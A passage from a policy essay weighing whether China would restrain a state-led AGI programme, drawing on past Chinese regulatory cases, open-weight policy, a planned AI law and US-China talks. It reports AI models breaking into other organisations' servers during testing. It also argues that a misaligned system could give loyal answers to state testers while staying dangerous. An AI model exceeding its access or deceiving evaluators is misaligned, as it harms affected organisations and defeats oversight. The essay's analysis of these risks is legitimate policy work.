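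GM crops fit Singer and Sheehan's version of that view less well. In 2009 China was behind American seed companies and stood to gain billions from the new rice, so their account predicts loose rules. The government held back anyway because much of the public distrusted the crop. Rivalry and economic need changed the policy only a decade later, when dependence on imports began to look dangerous.

### How much three cases can prove

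Suppose we start with no idea whether the Chinese state is cautious, so that the odds are even. Suppose too that a cautious state would certainly have shown restraint over chatbots, embryo editing and reactors, while an incautious one would have done so half the time in each case, for some reason unrelated to danger. Each case is then twice as likely under a cautious state. To find the new odds, we compare how likely each kind of state was to show restraint all three times:

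| Why an incautious state might show restraint | Its chance of doing so in all three cases | Odds that the state is cautious |
|---|---|---|
| A separate reason in each case | 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 | 8 to 1, or 89% |
| One reason for two cases, another for the third | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 4 to 1, or 80% |
| One common cause for all three | 1/2 | 2 to 1, or 67% |
| Somebody picked the cases because they showed restraint | 1, if enough such cases exist | 1 to 1, or 50% |

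These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often an incautious state would freeze its reactor programme. But they show that how the cases are related matters as much as how many there are.

The three cases can reasonably be treated as separate. They happened in 2011, 2018 and 2023, under two sets of leaders. Different agencies handled them, and a reactor meltdown has little in common with an edited embryo or a chatbot that insults the Party.

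A common cause fits better, though. A leadership that cared mainly about public anger and its own authority might well have acted much the same way in all three cases. It would have censored chatbots, jailed a scientist who had embarrassed the country, and stopped approving reactors in the week when Chinese shoppers were panic-buying iodised salt. GM rice is the best evidence for this explanation. Regulators judged it safe, but public hostility still helped to produce ten years of restraint. If public feeling can lead to restraint even where officials see no danger, restraint in the other cases is weaker evidence that they were worried about the danger itself.

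Public feeling doesn't obviously explain why the State Council sent back the first nuclear safety plan, or why regulators started on a driver-assistance standard a year before the Xiaomi crash. In both cases, officials were trying to prevent accidents. Odds of about 3 to 1 therefore seem reasonable, between the extremes of 2 to 1 and 8 to 1. Even that may be too high, because a careless state would have been almost as likely as a cautious one to imprison He Jiankui.

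Adding the train crash would not double the odds again, because the reactor and railway freezes are closer to one observation of the Chinese state than two. Both were decisions of a nervous government in 2011. Wen Jiabao chaired the meeting that froze reactor approvals and, less than five months later, the one that slowed the trains. The same stimulus boom had sped up both programmes. On the day of the railway meeting, Tu published an essay that treated the crash as a warning about China's nuclear targets.

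In the first weeks of Covid-19, Chinese authorities reprimanded doctors for warning about a new virus, which is evidence against caution. If a cautious state is half as likely as a careless one to do this, that episode alone lowers the odds that China is cautious from 3:1 to 1.5:1, or from 75% to 60%. The long lockdowns would raise those odds and the unprepared exit would lower them, so the result depends partly on whether we count the pandemic as one case or three.

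## Whether the record would carry over to a state-led AGI programme

The Chinese state eventually restrained all seven of these technologies, often after an obvious harm. It might not get the chance to do the same with AGI. Much of the work could stay inside a laboratory, a misaligned model might give no visible warning, an American rival might be close, and China's leaders might see the prize as decisive. Most of these differences would push Beijing towards taking more risk, though each has a decent counterargument.

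### Why AGI is a harder case

China exempts laboratories from its checks on chatbots until they want to reach the public. A state-led AGI programme might not do so for years, because its most valuable use could be to speed up its own research. Incidents in 2026 showed that models can be dangerous before they are released. According to ifeng, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI platform, during testing. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 evaluations and found three cases in which Claude had got into other organisations' systems, by means such as exploiting weak passwords.

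A state that owned the programme could learn of such incidents without a filing rule, because its officials would work on site. They could also stop a training run directly, which is more power than the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has over a private laboratory today. But they would also want the programme to succeed, and oversight from inside an institution can fail. Xinhua Hospital's own ethics committee, for example, approved Mei's treatment without the safety data it had asked for. Secrecy would therefore make a state-led programme less careful unless the leadership gave someone inside it the authority to say no, and it has not given even the nuclear regulator that much independence.

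The lack of a visible warning is a bigger problem for a state that usually acts after something has gone wrong. The best counterargument is that China stopped reactor approvals within days of Fukushima, a disaster in another country. Accidents at American laboratories could have the same effect, and ifeng presented China's plans for an AI law in November 2026 as a timely answer to the hacking incidents. But those incidents led only to a promise of legislation. That smaller response is reasonable judged by the damage, since a few break-ins did far less harm than three meltdowns, but with AGI, small incidents may be the only warning anyone gets.

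A country loses more by pausing when a rival is close behind or ahead. The pauses in self-driving cars showed that competition doesn't rule out a pause, but a carmaker that loses eight months can win its customers back later. In *AI 2027*, China is about six months behind America, so an eight-month pause that America didn't match would leave it 14 months behind, and its leaders might not expect another chance to catch up.

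How much risk they would take depends on what they think second place is worth. As an invented example, suppose they give a score of 1 to a future in which China gets AGI first and controls it, 0 to one in which AI takes over, and L, somewhere in between, to one in which America gets there first:

| What China does | Chance that AI takes over | China's chance of being first if it doesn't | Expected score | When it beats racing |
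|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races | 20% | 50% | 0.80 × (0.5 + 0.5L) | |
| Pauses alone, which removes most of the danger | 5% | 30% | 0.95 × (0.3 + 0.7L) | If L is above about 0.43 |
| Pauses alone, while America's AI stays dangerous | 15% | 30% | 0.85 × (0.3 + 0.7L) | If L is above about 0.74 |
| Pauses together with America | 5% | 50% | 0.95 × (0.5 + 0.5L) | Always |

Leaders who thought an American victory would nearly ruin them (L = 0.2) would race even if pausing alone removed most of the danger (0.48 for racing, 0.42 for pausing). With L at 0.6 they would pause (0.64 for racing, 0.68 for pausing), but only if America's AI was not a serious danger too. A joint pause is better for them whatever L is. The Chinese leadership in *AI 2027* is therefore consistent in pleading for a mutual slowdown while refusing to stop alone. The example also shows that Beijing could make a much more dangerous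 decision without any change in its ordinary appetite for risk, because the prize is larger than any it could have won by building a reactor.

One difference, however, should make Beijing more cautious about AGI. An AI that nobody controlled would threaten the Party's monopoly on power, and Beijing has taken political danger most seriously in its chatbot rules. It holds back chatbots over what they might say about Xi Jinping, so it ought to be alarmed by a system that could disobey him. But the CAC's testers look for disloyal answers, and a misaligned AGI could give loyal ones. The Party's fear of losing control would make it more careful only if its leaders believed engineers who warned that a well-behaved system might be dangerous.

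### Whether Beijing is trying to build AGI

All this assumes that China's leaders want AGI and think they can achieve it, which is disputed, partly because the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), is ambiguous. *Tongyong* can mean "general" or "general-purpose", so the phrase may refer to AI that matches people at most intellectual work, or just to AI that does more than one job, as any modern chatbot does.

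The top leaders first used the term in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, when the Politburo called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. According to ChinaTalk, a *People's Daily* article explained a couple of months later that the term meant general-purpose AI as opposed to specialised AI, and that the technology was still at an early stage. The Politburo may well have been thinking about chatbots.

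The Jamestown Foundation argued in October 2025 that AGI in the full sense had become central to the Chinese government's strategy. It traced the idea back to the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which lists "general artificial intelligence" among its research topics. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo that scientists should explore uncharted areas of AI. Beijing's city government promised in 2023 to explore new approaches to AGI, including systems modelled on the brain, and Shanghai began an AGI programme in April 2025. That August the State Council's plan for spreading AI through the economy set milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

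The Foundation's best point is that spreading AI and advancing it can support each other. Deployment brings in money and political support, which help to fund frontier research. The government's enthusiasm for AI in factories and hospitals is therefore not proof that it doesn't care about AGI, though sceptics often cite it as such.

But many of the documents the Jamestown Foundation cites fit the weaker meaning of the term just as well. At a meeting in June 2025, the industry ministry told officials to coordinate the development of "general large models" and "industry-specific large models". The foundation treats this as a sign that AGI had entered national industrial strategy, but "general" seems to mean only general-purpose here, since it is contrasted with models built for a single industry. The foundation also counts a competition in Inner Mongolia that drew about 120 companies. Local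 governments hold such contests for whatever is in fashion, so this one is weak evidence of what the Politburo expects.

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence is stronger evidence because the state is paying for work towards AGI in the full sense. The institute opened in 2020 with support from the city and two national ministries, and its director, Song-Chun Zhu, wants to build agents with the core mental abilities of a human.

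*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), a CSET study, describes the city as a test bed for another route to AGI, embodiment, in which an AI learns by acting in a real or simulated environment instead of from a fixed store of text. In 2021 a state institute, the technology company Huawei and a local development zone announced a plan to put AI into Wuhan's industry and commerce. In 2022 a second institute opened in Wuhan, with Zhu as its chief scientist, to build a "large-scale social simulator". The simulator models a society of millions of people so that officials can try out policies and spot trouble early, and Zhu has said it could monitor the movement of crowds. It had reached version 1.0 by October 2024. The developers hope that an AI connected to so much of a city's life will become more intelligent as it helps to run the city.

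The hardware in Wuhan doesn't look much like part of a race to AGI, though Hannas and colleagues treat it as confirmed that China and America are in one. In September 2024 the city's AI Computing Center, which hosts the project's main large model, had a capacity of 400 petaflops, or 400,000 trillion calculations a second. An H100, the Nvidia chip that American laboratories were then using in bulk, delivers about one petaflop at the precision usual for training. If the Wuhan figure uses the same precision, the centre had the capacity of about 400 of these chips, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. Embodied AI might need less computing power than large language models, as its supporters claim, but nobody has yet shown that it leads to AGI.

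China's safety checks for chatbots may not work for the Wuhan plan. Officials can test a chatbot after its developer finishes it and before it is released. The Wuhan system is supposed to keep learning while in use, so a test of last month's version might not apply to this month's. The developers' main safeguard is to build in values that suit the Party from the start. That might make the system obedient, but nobody knows how to confirm that an advanced AI has adopted the values its developers intended.

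Both studies rely on Zhu and his institutes, so they are not fully independent evidence of a national push.

The main opposing argument comes from a debate that ChinaTalk staged in early 2025 between two imaginary characters, a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. The Skeptic argues from China's spending. The country's AI "megaproject" of the late 2010s spent about $300 million, split among dozens of small research projects. When the industry ministry later included AGI in a funding round, it listed AGI alongside the metaverse and asked for data centres with just 1,024 chips. The Bank of China promised a trillion yuan (about $140 billion) for AI over five years, but that money also covers robots, new materials and biomanufacturing.

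The Skeptic also disputes that American export controls explain the lack of a Chinese sprint. By one estimate, China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but they were scattered among many smaller data centres and often underused. Many of those chips were probably weaker than the best American ones, and the state would have had to take them from their owners to concentrate them. But *AI 2027* has Beijing do just that, so the fact that it did not do so in 2024 is evidence about its priorities.

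The Believer's best evidence is DeepSeek, whose success in early 2025 impressed officials and investors. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, says the company's goal is AGI, and he met Xi and Premier Li Qiang within weeks of DeepSeek's breakthrough. Alibaba called AGI its ultimate goal and promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on computing over three years. These examples show that some companies want AGI and that the state approves of those companies. ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially about government policy. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Loke and Kyle Chan largely agree.

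ChinaTalk and the Jamestown Foundation are partly answering different questions, so both could be right. ChinaTalk asks whether China's leaders expect AI to surpass people within years and are acting accordingly, while the Jamestown Foundation asks whether AGI is among the state's goals. The state funds AGI research and would like it to succeed, but it doesn't spend or organise as if AGI were near. Takeover scenarios require leaders who see AGI as urgent, and the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that the state wants AGI.

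ChinaTalk also said it would revise its view if China drastically concentrated its resources and changed its official tone. The tone has shifted a little since then, with the call to "explore" AGI in the 2026 Five-Year Plan, but the concentration of resources has changed much less. In October 2026, according to Caixin, the national AI fund stood at 60 billion yuan, less than a sixth of what Alibaba alone had promised, and China had more than 6,600 AI companies. A state preparing a single national project would probably want fewer companies and a much bigger fund, though a secret budget wouldn't show up in these figures.

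China's chip purchases also suggest that its leaders expect a long competition and worry about depending on America. The best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence is the H200, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that there had been "a paucity of orders" because China was trying to build its own chip industry. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that he thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. Bessent was defending American policy at the time, and Chinese companies had also been renting computing power abroad, which Washington moved to restrict that same week. Still, if China's leaders expected AGI to decide the competition in the next year or two, they would surely buy every H200 they could get.

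### Open weights and what they cost in control

Chinese laboratories publish the weights of many of their best models, and officials count this as a success. On 31 July 2026 Jiang Yi, a spokesman for the economic planning agency, listed trillion-parameter open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot among the year's breakthroughs. He said people worldwide had downloaded Chinese models more than 10 billion times, Sina reported. In November another agency official, Wang Ruomeng, said China would keep encouraging open development through the Five-Year Plan to 2030. ifeng cites a study by MIT and Hugging Face in which Chinese open models took 17.1% of global downloads over a year, passing America's 15.8% for the first time. Developers had built more than 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen series alone.

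Beijing has let Alibaba and DeepSeek give their best models to American companies, which it would be unlikely to do if it saw those models as the key to defeating America. This counts against the view that Beijing is racing. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese laboratories share weights with one another and guard them from foreigners, but China's actual policy so far has been nearly the opposite.

The open release of model weights is just as hard to reconcile with the view that the Chinese state is cautious, because nobody can recall weights once they are published. Defenders of open models usually argue that outsiders can inspect them and find flaws, and that the models published so far aren't dangerous enough to justify secrecy. The second claim was probably true of early models, but it gets harder to maintain as models improve. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that attackers are already using "dangerous"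 Chinese models to break into computer systems, though he was arguing for American superiority and so had a reason to stress the danger.

Beijing's support for open weights shows that it accepts some risk, though only a modest amount so far. The policy gives China influence abroad and does the Party little harm, because foreigners who strip out a model's safeguards mostly harm other foreigners. If a model were capable enough to threaten China itself, officials would have to choose between the prestige of publishing it and the danger of letting everyone have it, and they haven't said how they would decide.

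### The AI law and the safety benchmark

China's State Council began work on an AI law in 2023. In March 2026, the justice minister, He Rong, said the government would speed up its study of AI legislation that year. The planning agency made a similar promise in July and repeated it on 3 November, when Wang Ruomeng said officials would accelerate a basic, comprehensive AI law. Caixin reported the next day that China still had no national law specifically on AI, so there was not yet a binding duty under such a law to report an accident.

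Wang announced that safety standards and ethical rules would cover the whole life cycle of an AI system, which starts with data and training. The 2023 rules apply only once a system is offered to the public. If the new standards were compulsory and applied to models that never leave the laboratory, they would fill the largest gap in the present system. Neither condition is certain, and Wang did not say which models the standards would cover or who would enforce them.

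The plan also loosens some controls. According to ifeng, companies would get transition periods to reduce compliance costs, and regulatory sandboxes where they could try out products with some rules relaxed. In return, developers and operators would have to manage risks better and disclose dangers, incidents and vulnerabilities. The planning agency's growing influence also helped weaken the generative AI rules in 2023. In July the agency's spokesman compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, but those aims will sometimes conflict.

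Judging by Taishan and the gene-editing deaths, a law could do the most good by requiring disclosure. A duty to report AI incidents would need much larger penalties than the gene therapy rules set for hospitals, because an AGI programme would have far more to hide.

The industry ministry has backed a safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models. This is useful, especially because few Chinese developers have published the results of their own risk evaluations. But a benchmark restrains a laboratory only if a bad score has consequences. The 2012 nuclear safety plan set a numerical target that designers had to meet before they could build. No comparable rule requires developers to stop training an AI model once its capabilities pass a set limit.

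### Talks with Washington

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold new talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). On 20 September, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York to discuss trade and AI (The Korea Times, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called that conversation the two countries' first AI dialogue under their trade negotiations, in a statement carried by Wallstreetcn.

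Xi then visited the White House. In the official Chinese account that Yicai published, he told President Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed to continue the dialogue, with another round in November, and to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would take place by November.

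By China's count, the dialogue has met once, as part of a trade negotiation. There is no public sign that the November round took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi again called for AI to remain under human control, but Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, mentions no session of the AI dialogue. On 24 November, a picture caption in Caixin still described the next round as due that month. Officials may have met privately, or the round may have been delayed by a few weeks, since Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

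The agenda was fairly ambitious. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations. Its article on the November talks, reprinted by Wallstreetcn as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, sets out three goals. The two countries would agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a side that fails to report them. They would also bring other countries into the discussion. Bessent said he also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

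None of this has required Beijing to give anything up yet. As the country that is behind, China has reason to want talks whether or not its leaders fear misalignment. A reporting duty with real penalties would be different, because it would oblige Chinese officials to tell a rival promptly about a failure that they might not even want their own superiors to hear about. If Beijing accepted that duty and then honoured it after an accident of its own, it would be behaving quite differently from the officials who handled Taishan or the first weeks of Covid-19.

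Bessent told CNBC that both leaders also agreed at the Shenzhen meeting that humans should take part in any major military decision that uses AI. In the Chinese account, Xi made only the general point about human control. Neither country has an obvious reason to want machines starting wars on their own, so a promise to avoid this is weak evidence of how much risk either would take to win a race.

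### Official warnings and what has followed them

Chinese officials now talk about losing control of AI in much stronger terms than they did a few years ago. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the problems of global AI governance. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. China's minister of state security has also called for controls on AI risks, though a minister in that post may well be as concerned about leaks and foreign spies as about misaligned AI.

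These warnings matter because officials will find it hard to say later that nobody told them. But China's nuclear regulator warned in 2009 about building too fast, and approvals stopped only after Fukushima. If the *Qiushi* essay is a warning of the same kind, we shouldn't expect it to change much by itself. A few weeks is also too short to judge its effect.

So far the warnings have not led to any known limit on work inside Chinese laboratories. General laws on data, state secrets and research ethics still apply to training, but the chatbot rules don't require permission to train a more capable model or to use it internally. The law that might require this doesn't exist yet.

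There is also no publicly known case of the Chinese government making a laboratory delay a model because of its capabilities, though the CAC might not have disclosed one. The innocent explanation is that Chinese models have trailed American ones by some months, so none has been capable enough to need delaying. That will soon change if Chinese laboratories keep up their present pace. One of them will then have a model as capable as the two that Washington made Anthropic withdraw in June 2026, and may want to publish the weights. What Chinese officials do in the weeks before that release will be the first direct evidence of how they treat a dangerous AI system built in China.
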